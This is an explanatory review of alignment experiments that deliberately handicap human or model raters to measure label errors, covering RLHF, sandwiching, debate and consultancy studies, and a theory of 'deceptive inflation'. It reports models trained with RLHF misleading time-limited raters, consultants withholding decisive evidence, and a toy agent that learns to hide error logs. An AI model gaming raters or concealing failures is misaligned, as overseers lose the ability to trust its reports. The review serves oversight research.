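# Deliberately Handicapped Raters: Experiments with a Known Gap Between Human or Model Labels and the Truth

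## How researchers build a known gap between labels and truth

Developers of AI systems rely on people, and increasingly on other AI systems, to judge the quality of a model's outputs. Some of those judgments are wrong, and in ordinary use nobody knows which ones, because there is nothing better to check them against. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, therefore produce the errors on purpose. They choose a task whose answers they already know, withhold those answers from handicapped raters, and compare the raters' judgments with them. Handicapped raters are people or models whose ability to judge has been deliberately reduced by hiding information, setting a time limit, or choosing a less capable model.

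### How judgments become a training signal

Developers usually train language models on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks this into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions and follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of outputs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores the quality of any piece of text with a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. In that last step, the reward model replaces the raters and scores outputs that no person reads.

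Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A score gap of 0 gives each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scored answer an 88% chance. Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all comparisons, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. This loss depends on which answer the rater chose, not on which was better. Suppose A is better and the reward model already scores it 2 points above B. If the rater chose A, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If the rater chose B by mistake, the loss is 2.13, and training lowers A's score and raises B's, just as it would if the label were right and the scores were wrong.

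Even ordinary preference labels can be wrong. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people make these judgments under instructions and time pressure, and a labeler may reward confidence in a wrong answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish the true reward (whether the answer is correct), the human reward (what a person with limited time thinks of it) and the reward used in training, which is an automatic imitation of the human reward. Without an answer key, a developer can measure how well the reward model imitates its raters but not how accurate the raters are.

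The usual accuracy figure for reward models has the same limitation. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward-model uncertainty, uses the win rate, which is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the rater's preferred answer higher. A reward model that agreed with the raters every time, including when they were wrong, would score 100%.

Looking for disagreement among several raters doesn't reveal the errors they share. In a programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Their verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, but with the outcome of the full set of tests at only 0.49. If correctness were the only thing the verdicts had in common, they should have correlated more strongly with the tests than with each other. The students evidently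 agreed on something else as well, which counting their disagreements would not have revealed.

### Sandwiching and its artificial version

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a method she called sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. She started with the language model GPT-3, whose training data held so much medical text that it could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on an internet forum, but which imitated those strangers by default. She wanted to know how people who know less than a model could get its best advice and tell whether they had succeeded. Cotra suggested practicing on cases where somebody can tell. Researchers pick a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's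 judgments. In one of her examples, people fluent in both English and French first train a translation model, and people who barely know one of the two languages then try to match the result using their own process.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an experiment. In their version, the non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including anything experts have already written, because it would give them the knowledge they are supposed to lack. The experts only evaluate the non-experts' results at the end of a cycle. For their first trial, they simplified the design further by using multiple-choice questions with an existing answer key in place of the experts.

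Cotra wanted a setup for testing ways to help weak raters. Without the help, the same setup can measure how often raters are wrong and on what kinds of items. The raters do not have to be real non-experts. A reader's comment under Cotra's post pointed out that researchers can take people who are able to do the task and give them too little time or withhold some relevant facts.

In 2022 Samuel Bowman, who was on sabbatical at the AI company Anthropic, suggested speeding up sandwiching experiments by replacing the non-expert human with a language model. He called this artificial sandwiching. Sandwiching with people usually takes several weeks to set up, because researchers have to design and pilot a procedure, often through many rounds. Each item then takes a participant tens of minutes of hard thinking. With a model, trying out a new procedure takes a few hours. The model needs some constraint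 that keeps it from solving the task alone, but it must still be good enough to make a real attempt at the human's part.

In one of Bowman's examples, a model with a short context (the amount of text it can take in at once) has to answer a question about a long piece of writing. It can consult an assistant model whose context fits the whole text, but its instructions warn that the assistant is not always consistent or trustworthy, so it has to cross-examine the assistant extensively. In another example, a small model judges a debate between two more capable models over an exam question, and one debater is told to defend a wrong answer. Bowman did not think these setups could replace work with people, which remained his priority, because they give no practice in collecting human judgments and the weak and strong models may not even differ in their goals.

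*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies the sandwich design to website development. In its main experiments, the non-expert is simulated by a language model. The answer key is a list of requirements based on real websites, and another model checks which of them the finished specification meets. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the strong model, specifications met 36% of the requirements when it conversed freely with the simulated user and 55% when it asked a structured series of small questions.

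### The parts of the design

An experiment with handicapped raters needs a task, a handicap, and a source of reference labels. Researchers must also decide what information the reward model receives and what the handicapped labels will be used for.

The task must have answers that someone can establish with confidence, and the raters should be able to find those answers without the handicap. Questions about a long story meet both conditions if people have the story and enough time to read it. The handicap must be strong enough to cause errors but mild enough that raters still make a real attempt, because researchers learn little about judgment from guesses.

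A reference label is the answer that counts as true in the experiment. It can come from people without the handicap, specialists, automatic tests or a stronger model. In fully simulated experiments, it comes from another reward model, called the gold reward model. Any of these sources can be wrong. Wen and colleagues take their reference labels for QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions, from three to five people who answered without a time limit. For APPS, a set of programming problems, they count a solution as correct if it passes every test, on average 34 per problem, but a faulty program can occasionally pass them all. In pilots with human participants, Bowman and colleagues found recurring formatting errors in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Every error rate in this literature is therefore relative to a reference, and a mistake in the reference can be counted as a mistake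 by the rater.

Researchers also choose the reward model's input. If the raters read only an extract of a story, the researchers can give the reward model the same extract, so it also lacks the information that would have corrected the raters. They can instead give it the whole story, which contains the evidence against a wrong label, although training on the raters' labels doesn't teach it to use that evidence.

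Researchers can use handicapped labels to train a model or only to evaluate one. Wen and colleagues used their time-limited raters only for evaluation. The raters judged outputs from before and after training, which relied on other signals. Errors in evaluation labels make the assessment of a model less accurate but don't change the model, whereas errors in training labels affect what it learns. An experiment that trains a model on handicapped labels also needs a second copy trained on the reference labels for comparison. Otherwise, a poor result could be due to either poor labels or a model too weak for the task.

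### Found gaps and manufactured gaps

Raters who merely know less than experts do not count as handicapped here. GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is an example. Specialists wrote the questions, and highly educated people from other fields tried to answer them with access to the web. These non-experts did badly because they had not spent years studying the subject. That gap is real and useful, but the researchers did not create it. They cannot choose its size or temporarily remove it to see whether the same person would then judge correctly.

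Researchers can remove a gap they manufactured. If they give the reader the rest of the story, or another twenty minutes, the errors should largely disappear. If the errors persist, something other than the handicap caused them. The experiment by Bowman and colleagues contains both a gap that already existed and a manufactured one. Many of its MMLU questions call for specialized knowledge that the participants never had. Its QuALITY questions are within reach of any college-educated English speaker who reads a story of about 5,000 words. That ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers allowed five.

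Some participants do well despite the handicap. Each task had five participants, and one in each group scored far higher without the model's help than the other four did: 84% against 57% on MMLU, and 89% against 49% on timed QuALITY. Both also beat the model. The researchers left these two people out of the results because the design assumes that participants lack something the model can supply. That is defensible in a test of whether assistance helps. It would be bad practice in a study of how wrong handicapped raters are, because removing the people who cope with a handicap makes it look worse than it is.

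### Counting the errors

A label error occurs when the handicapped rater's label differs from the reference label. Suppose the reference marks 60 of 100 answers right and 40 wrong, and the rater approves 54 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones.

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Answer is wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

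The label agrees with the reference in 54 + 24 = 78 cases. Label accuracy is 78%, and there are 22 label errors. The false positive rate concerns the wrong answers alone: the rater approved 16 of the 40, which makes 40%. Accuracy can conceal this entirely. A stricter rater who approved 38 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones would also reach 78%, with a false positive rate of zero. Training on the strict rater's labels would throw away good answers. Training on the lenient rater's labels would reward bad ones, and a model that learned to produce more answers like those 16 would win more approval while getting worse. (When Wen and colleagues compare a model before and after training, they compute the false positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong, so that the two rates refer to the same questions.)

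The effect of errors also depends on whether they repeat. A random error might not recur with another rater or on another try, but raters under the same handicap repeat a systematic error because what they can see misleads them. Suppose raters choose the better answer in 70% of comparisons of some type and err at random in the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting score gap is about 0.85 in favor of the better answer, because σ(0.85) is about 0.7. The reward model ranks the pair correctly, but with a smaller gap than it should. If something misleading in the worse answer instead draws 70% of the choices to it, the best-fitting gap is about 0.85 in the wrong direction, and a larger dataset only makes the estimate of that wrong value more precise.

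A reward model can come with an estimate of its own uncertainty, which might flag such cases. Uncertainty has two sources, which *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates with two examples. Even the best model of a coin can give only probabilities before a toss, and this uncertainty is called aleatoric. A person who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but that uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary would resolve it. In a reward model, the aleatoric part comes from labels that vary for the same pair of answers, and the epistemic part comes from having too few comparisons to learn from. Researchers most often estimate the epistemic part by training several reward models from different random starting points and measuring the spread of their scores, as *RewardUQ* describes.

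The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of data points that overlap when the learner has only one feature but separate cleanly when it has a second. More examples with only the first feature would not remove the overlap. A reward model given only the raters' extract of a story is like the learner with one feature, and for some questions the full text would supply the missing information.

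A common measure of how well a warning sign picks out wrong labels is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Each label gets a warning score, such as the reward model's uncertainty about that answer. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. The worked example has 22 wrong labels and 78 right ones, which make 1,716 pairs. If the wrong label has the higher score in 1,287 of them, the AUROC is 0.75. Random warnings give 0.5, perfect warnings give 1, and a value below 0.5 means that right labels tend to have higher scores than wrong ones. Calculating the AUROC requires knowing which labels are wrong.

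## Withholding information from raters

Suppose a language model answers questions about research papers after reading each one in full. Raters who read only the abstract label its answers right or wrong, and a second group reads the whole paper and supplies the reference labels. The raters may be as intelligent and careful as the second group, but they have less information, and the researchers know exactly what is missing.

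Withholding information from raters is an easy way to put a model ahead of them, because nobody has to build an unusually capable model or recruit people who are bad at the task. The handicap does have to be large enough to leave room for improvement. To check this, researchers first train the model in the ordinary way on labels from raters who read only a paper's abstract. If its answers match those of people who read the whole paper, the handicap was too mild to study. If they don't, the researchers can repeat the training with a larger model. If the larger model does no better, the labels are probably limiting it, and it makes sense to try a remedy. For example, one model could learn from raters' judgments of relevance to pick out the most relevant passage of the paper, and a second model could answer from that passage.

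Raters who see only a paper's abstract can make random or systematic errors, depending on whether the abstract is uninformative or misleading. If they are asked how many participants dropped out and the abstract doesn't mention it, they have to guess. Their guesses may differ, so the errors are mostly random. A misleading abstract produces systematic errors. For example, if it reports that a treatment worked but the results section limits that success to one small subgroup, careful raters will agree on the wrong answer.

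### Hiding the story

Most experiments of this kind use the science fiction stories in QuALITY, because nobody can work out what happens in an invented story from general knowledge. Judges choose between the right answer and a wrong one that earlier readers found tempting, so the error rates apply to hard cases.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) partly withheld the story by giving 194 crowdworkers only 90 seconds with it for each question, so time pressure contributed to the errors. With the story alone, workers chose the right answer between 62.5% and 70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. Accuracy rose to between 72.3% and 74.0% when workers also saw short excerpts that writers who knew the whole story had chosen to support one answer or the other. When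 workers saw the writers' arguments along with the excerpts, accuracy was between 67.7% and 71.7%.

The length of an argument also had a small but systematic effect on the workers' choices. Every ten extra words raised the share of workers choosing the argument's answer by about 1.2 percentage points, even though arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones.

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. In their final judgments, judges with the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. Judges who also had arguments and counter-arguments were wrong 20.7% of the time and more often wrong with high confidence, although the difference in accuracy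 was not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the payments so that abstaining was the better choice unless a judge was at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14% in both conditions, but right answers also fell by about eight points. Judges had evidently known that some of their wrong answers were guesses, but they believed the wrong answers that remained were right.

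In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) withheld the entire story from judges. Their 19 participants, most of them members of New York University's debate team, served both as judges and as experts who had read the story. Before receiving any help, judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct. In 91% of debates their estimates were between 45% and 55%, so they began with almost no information about which answer was correct.

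The experts then argued in writing and quoted short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. In a "consultancy", the judge questions a single expert, who must defend a randomly assigned answer and therefore argues for the wrong one about half the time. In a debate, two experts defend the two answers. Judges saw on average only 5.8% of the story in consultancies between people and 3.5% in debates.

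Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept this arrangement but used language models as the experts and both people and models as judges. They retained 21 of their 30 human recruits, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. This method didn't use the right answers to choose raters, but it couldn't screen out errors the raters shared.

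| Study and judges | No help | One expert | Two opposing experts | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | near 50% (judges' own estimates) | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Without the text, the models did no better than chance. The 60% for people comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, and the wording of some of those may have given the answer away. The last column does not reach 100% partly because the reference labels are imperfect. The experts in Michael and colleagues' experiment thought about one question in ten was arguable even after reading the story, so some of the recorded errors may not be errors.

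### Guessing and being misled

The average for consultancy combines cases where the consultant defends the right answer with cases where the consultant defends the wrong one. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human experts defending the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time, which is fewer errors than guessing would have produced. But a judge who has been persuaded of a wrong answer, unlike one who knows they are guessing, has reasons to believe it, and other judges who read the same exchange are likely to find the same reasons convincing.

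The experts could mislead the judge without inventing anything, by quoting real passages that fitted their answer and leaving out the ones that refuted it. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistaken consultancies they analyzed, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of an expert defending the wrong answer. In Khan and colleagues' analysis, the figure was 74%. Asking for the evidence often doesn't help, because if no contrary passage turns up, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the expert is holding it back.

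Repeating a judgment shows whether errors are random or systematic. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, judge each question several times and took the majority verdict. In debates this raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, so some of the errors had been random. In consultancies it lowered accuracy by up to half a point. More votes didn't help when the one-sided evidence pointed to the wrong answer. Majority votes among people did improve accuracy in consultancies, but the researchers had assigned the expert's answer separately for each judge, so a vote on one question could combine judges who had heard the case for the right answer with judges who had heard the case for the wrong one.

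Khan and colleagues had the consultant model write several versions of an argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. As the number of versions grew, consultants defending wrong answers became more convincing relative to those defending right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. The experiment involved no training, but RLHF applies the same pressure by training models to win raters' approval.

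How often a handicap misleads judges therefore depends on who chooses what they see. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the consultant in 2023, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. GPT-4 at the time argued for false answers so poorly that judges could tell. Human experts had fooled judges with the same handicap far more often. The difficulty of the question also matters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges who heard from a single consultant got 73.5% of easy questions right but only 56.7% of hard ones.

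### Hidden text and limited ability

In these experiments, giving raters the story should correct most of their errors. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that hiding text is therefore too narrow a model of the gap between people and superhuman AI. Such systems would probably also surpass people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. Quoting a proof to someone who can't follow it won't help them understand it. They argue that the gap in an experiment should ideally come from differences in several capabilities as well as in information.

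The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, therefore compared nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three of them, the experts had an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, including mathematics and logic problems, the judge and experts had the same material, so a judge's only possible disadvantage was being less capable. The ninth used images that both could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the experts, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

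When there was an article, every judge, including the weakest, did best by reading it. Judges that couldn't read it were more accurate after hearing a debate than when answering alone, except for Gemma 7B, which gained nothing. On the text tasks with no hidden article, judges moderately weaker than the experts gained little or nothing from a debate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges who can't see the article depend more on the experts because they have no other source for the facts. If that's right, experiments with hidden text will overstate how many of a rater's errors outside help can remove.

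They also looked at consultancies in which the expert defended the answer it would have given anyway. That is closer to normal use, where nobody tells the model to be wrong. The expert's own answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 84% of the text questions without one. The judges found the expert about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. Most labels from such judges would be correct, but only because the expert usually was. The remaining labels would approve the expert's mistakes, and training the expert on them would reinforce those mistakes.

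The objection to hidden text is a good one for proofs and other work that a rater can see but not understand. But sometimes missing information is the actual problem rather than a proxy for a different one. An AI assistant may read web pages that its user never opens, or run dozens of commands and report only the result, so the user rates work they never saw.

### A theory of raters who see part of what happened

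Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards in that situation. Let s be everything that happened during a task and G(s) its true value to the rater. The rater sees only O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief about what lies behind it. B(t | O(s)) is the probability that the rater gives to the sequence of events t after seeing O(s). The value of s as it looks to the rater is the average over these possibilities:

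G_obs(s) = Σ B(t | O(s)) · G(t), summed over every t the rater considers possible.

The rater compares two pieces of work by these apparent values, preferring s to u with probability σ(β(G_obs(s) − G_obs(u))), where β measures how consistently the rater picks whatever looks better. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with apparent value in place of true value. With enough comparisons, a reward model learns G_obs, and training then favors the behavior with the highest average G_obs. The raters in this theory choose sensibly given what they believe, so real raters should do no better. They misjudge the work because they don't know how the agent behaves. A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how often the agent concealed failures would, on average, value its behavior correctly.

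A rater may overestimate or underestimate the value of a piece of work. For a given way of behaving, let E⁺ be the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate. Average apparent value minus average true value is then E⁺ − E⁻. If a behavior has a higher apparent value than the truly best behavior but a lower true value, its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, so the rater must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both.

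Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation," because the agent gains approval by making its work look better than it is. They call the decrease in underestimation "overjustification," because the agent gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating it. They prove that, when the same events always produce the same observation, training that goes wrong for lack of information must produce at least one of the two. Both terms apply whether or not the agent intends these effects.

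In one of their examples, an agent installs a driver and may then try to install a second piece of software, and the rater sees only the log. The driver earns 1 point and the second installation earns 10, while a failed attempt loses 5. The agent can suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace, but the rater values a hidden failure one point lower than a logged one. The possible totals are 11 for success, −4 for a logged failure, −5 for a hidden failure, and 1 for stopping after the driver.

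Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time. When a log shows only the driver, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. The rater therefore values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the installation and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the installation and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
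| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but training selects hiding them because that looks best to the rater. On average, the rater overestimates the value of hiding errors by 1.5 points.

This example includes both uninformative and misleading observations. If raters compare a hidden failure with an agent that simply stopped, the two logs are identical, so raters choose each half the time, although one outcome is truly 6 points better. If they compare a hidden failure with a logged one, the hidden failure appears to be worth −2 and the logged one −4. With β = 1, raters choose the hidden failure 88% of the time, although it is truly 1 point worse. More labels would not correct either result. Raters disagree more in the first case than in the second, which matters for a reward model's estimate of its own uncertainty.

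In this example, a rater who thinks a hidden failure is more than 5/6 likely will prefer the logged failure, so training will select honest logging. But suspicion can also make training select the wrong policy. Suppose the second installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so that the agent should stop after the driver and earn 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that a short log conceals a failure values stopping at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. An attempt with full logging is worth −2.5 on average, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore selects the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because the full log removes any suspicion that the agent is hiding something. This error is called overjustification. If the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads standard training to the right policy.

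These are toy problems with simulated raters. The theory shows which behavior the training rewards, but not how often real raters hold beliefs that would cause trouble.

### Correcting for what raters believe

An older experiment points to a possible remedy. Evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed it had grasped it and gave positive feedback. Lang and Forré (2025) observe in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that this feedback is still useful to someone who knows what the evaluators believed, because it shows that they value grasping. The mistake is to treat their approval as approval of what the hand actually did.

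Lang and colleagues had already tested this idea on their installation problems. They gave the learning system the rater's exact beliefs and had it look for true values that would explain the rater's choices. In three of four cases, the system found the best policy where ordinary training did not, though they attribute one of the three to luck.

The failure came from a limit that better learning can't remove. Suppose two candidate value functions differ by an amount D(s) for each sequence of events s. If the average of D under the rater's beliefs is zero for every possible observation, the two functions predict the same choices. In the installation example, a successful attempt produces the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages. The labels determine only the average value of these two outcomes, so the learning system could explain every label while assigning a very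 high value to success with suppressed errors and a low one to success without. The agent would then still learn to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues proved that when no such ambiguity exists, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the values.

It is unrealistic to expect exact beliefs from a rater, because nobody forms a probability distribution over every possible sequence of shell commands. Lang and Forré therefore describe a rater's belief as a list of features and the degree to which the rater thinks each is present, such as "the ball is in the hand" or "the proof is correct." The rater's score is the sum of these degrees, each multiplied by how much the rater likes the feature. The scores determine the true values if the rater's beliefs, taken over all observations, vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. If a rater always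 believed that two features occurred together, we could learn only their combined value from the scores. If one of them could in fact occur alone, its value would remain unknown.

This version also applies to raters who see everything. A rater can see a whole proof and still misjudge whether it is correct. The formula represents this error the same way as one caused by a hidden page, because in both cases the rater's believed features differ from the real ones. This partly answers Kenton and colleagues' objection, since one theory can describe both gaps. The gaps still differ in practice, because researchers can reveal a hidden page but can't supply a skill the rater lacks.

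Developers would still need to find out what raters believe. Lang and Forré prove that developers can use a richer set of features in place of the rater's exact list, provided that a linear formula can translate the richer set into the rater's features in a way that fits the rater's beliefs, and that the beliefs in the richer model also vary enough. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might supply such a set. Their paper is theoretical and this proposal is preliminary, with experiments left to future work.

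## Limiting the time raters have

Raters with a tight time limit have all the information they need but not enough time to go through it. This handicap is the closest to ordinary rating work. In September 2025 Varsha Bansal reported in the Guardian, in an article reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, that the time limit for one rater of Google's Gemini models had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time the rater had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words. Bloomberg had earlier seen documents with deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer, according to OSNews.

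### How a clock produces errors

At an ordinary reading speed, a person reads between a tenth and a fifth of a QuALITY story in three minutes. A rater with so little time therefore skims or searches for words from the question, leaving most of the text unread. This is similar to hiding the text, except that raters choose which part they see.

A time limit reduces the number of checks a rater can run on a program. Suppose a faulty program fails on 30% of possible test inputs. A rater who tries two inputs at random will miss the fault 49% of the time (0.7²), and one who tries ten will miss it about 3% of the time. But if the program fails only on very large inputs and the rater tries only small ones, ten checks are no better than two. More time would help this rater only if they used it for a different kind of check.

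When raters run out of time to check an answer, they have to judge it by something else, such as how confident or fluent it sounds. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed responses because the responses were assertive, flattering or long.

A simple formula separates these effects. Let f be the share of items on which the rater finds the decisive evidence in time, and let g be the rater's accuracy on the rest. If finding the evidence always leads to the right answer, then

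accuracy = f + (1 − f) · g.

A tighter time limit lowers f, the share of cases in which raters find the evidence. When they don't find it, their accuracy, g, is 0.5 on a two-option question if they guess and lower if something misleads them. Suppose raters are right 58% of the time. They may have found the evidence in 16% of cases and guessed in the rest (0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5), which produces random errors. Or they may have found it in 40% of cases and been right in only 30% of the rest (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.3), which produces many systematic errors. We can't tell which happened from accuracy at a single time limit.

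### A precedent in image labeling

Before anyone deliberately hurried raters for alignment research, crowdsourcing researchers did it to get cheaper labels. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) showed workers a stream of images at 100 milliseconds each, asked them to press a key whenever they saw, for example, a dog, and told them they would miss some. Workers who set their own pace took 1.7 seconds per image. To choose a speed for a new task, the researchers started from the workers' own pace and shortened the display time until the combined labels became less precise.

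People took 378 milliseconds on average to react, so at this speed a key press came three or four images late. If all the workers had seen the images in the same order, they would have marked the same wrong image. Krishna and colleagues gave each worker a different random order, so the late presses landed on different images. They then used the usual delay to estimate which image each worker had meant. Because the errors were now random instead of systematic, combining several workers' answers could remove them.

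With five hurried workers per image, 97% of the images labeled positive really were positive, the same as with three unhurried workers. But the hurried workers found only 81% of the positive images, while the unhurried workers found 96%. Ten hurried workers per image also found 96%, in about a fifth of the total working time that three unhurried workers needed. Each additional worker helped less, though, and 72% of the missed images were unusual examples of their category, so the misses were not purely random.

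The same speed was a mild handicap for some tasks and a severe one for others. At 100 milliseconds, five workers found 94% of the dogs but only 74% of the pictures of people eating breakfast. When workers had to react to images without a dog, they found just 31%, and they reached 90% only when the researchers slowed the stream to 500 milliseconds. A person can notice a dog at a glance but has to look over the whole picture to be sure there isn't one. Raters who check an AI's answer for mistakes are in a similar position, since they can approve it only after finding nothing wrong.

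### Timed readers and hard questions

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) used a time limit to find questions that most people could not answer by skimming. Workers read a question and its four options for as long as they liked, then saw the text for 40 seconds. After the text disappeared, they had five more seconds to choose. Five people answered each question this way, while others read the whole text without a time limit. A question went into the hard half of the set if most of the timed readers got it wrong and the untimed readers agreed on an answer. Question writers earned a bonus for each such question.

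Timed readers were right 48.2% of the time, and individual untimed readers agreed with the final answer 91.2% of the time. Both groups came from the same pool of 45 workers, which is good evidence that the time limit caused most of the errors. The researchers also included easy questions that a quick search could settle, and timed readers got 83.8% of those right, so they were making a real attempt.

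If all five readers guessed among four options, at least three would be wrong about 90% of the time. The hard half therefore includes many questions on which hurried readers had no idea of the answer, as well as questions that misled them.

The time limit also handicapped workers less as they gained practice. Their accuracy under the limit rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last. Pang and colleagues say this was probably because workers found better ways to search.

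### Five minutes and an assistant

Bowman and colleagues set a time limit for QuALITY but not for MMLU. Participants answered 100 questions alone and a different 100 while conversing with a 52-billion-parameter language model. For QuALITY, the model had the whole story in its context. The results below come from the four participants the researchers kept for each task.

| Accuracy | MMLU, no time limit | QuALITY, five minutes |
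|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 written-out attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people, each with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |

Each participant working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result alone. On QuALITY, participants had no time to read the whole story, so they relied on the model's reading and checked some of it by asking for quotations and searching the story for them.

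The time limit seems to have reduced that checking. On MMLU, participants often asked the model about each option in a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between to expose inconsistencies. They cleared it an average of twice per question on MMLU and once per ten questions on timed QuALITY, where they rarely used this strategy.

People working alone under the time limit knew they were mostly guessing. Their average confidence was 38%, lower than their accuracy. When they could consult the model, it rose to 75%, close to their accuracy. But the votes that combined all four people's answers reached the highest possible confidence on 89 of the 100 QuALITY questions, and only 88% of those answers were right. About 11 of the 14 wrong answers had the highest possible confidence. This is partly because the researchers multiplied the participants' probabilities, which treats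 their mistakes as independent even though all four consulted the same model.

### Training a model, then timing its judges

Wen and colleagues changed the answers that people had to judge, which neither earlier experiment did. They trained models with reinforcement learning and compared how often timed raters misjudged the models' answers before and after training. For reading questions, 35 people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They saw the story, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. For programs, ten students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task, never showed anyone the same question twice, and didn't tell raters which version of the model they were judging. They also dismissed recruits who cheated, were careless or were very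 inaccurate during practice, which probably made the remaining raters better than average.

The timed raters' labels did not train the models. The training signals came from elsewhere:

- The task-specific reward model for reading questions learned from the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, who had no time limit but couldn't read the story.
- The general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
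- For programs, there was no reward model. A program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the set.

The program reward was the only training reward in the experiment that simulated a hurried rater. Its mistakes followed a fixed rule, like those of several other simulated raters in this literature. In a pilot study, the students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers based the rule on that habit. They counted a test as simple if many of the untrained model's programs passed it. The rule's verdicts correlated with the students' at 0.59, almost as well as the students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

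| Training signal | Raters' judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while the models' true accuracy hardly changed. On the reading questions, the false positive rates are more informative than the error rates. A rater who flipped a coin would approve half of the wrong answers. Raters approved slightly less than half before training and much more than half afterward. In the formula above, g had fallen below 0.5, meaning that raters who ran out of time were following an argument to the wrong answer rather than guessing.

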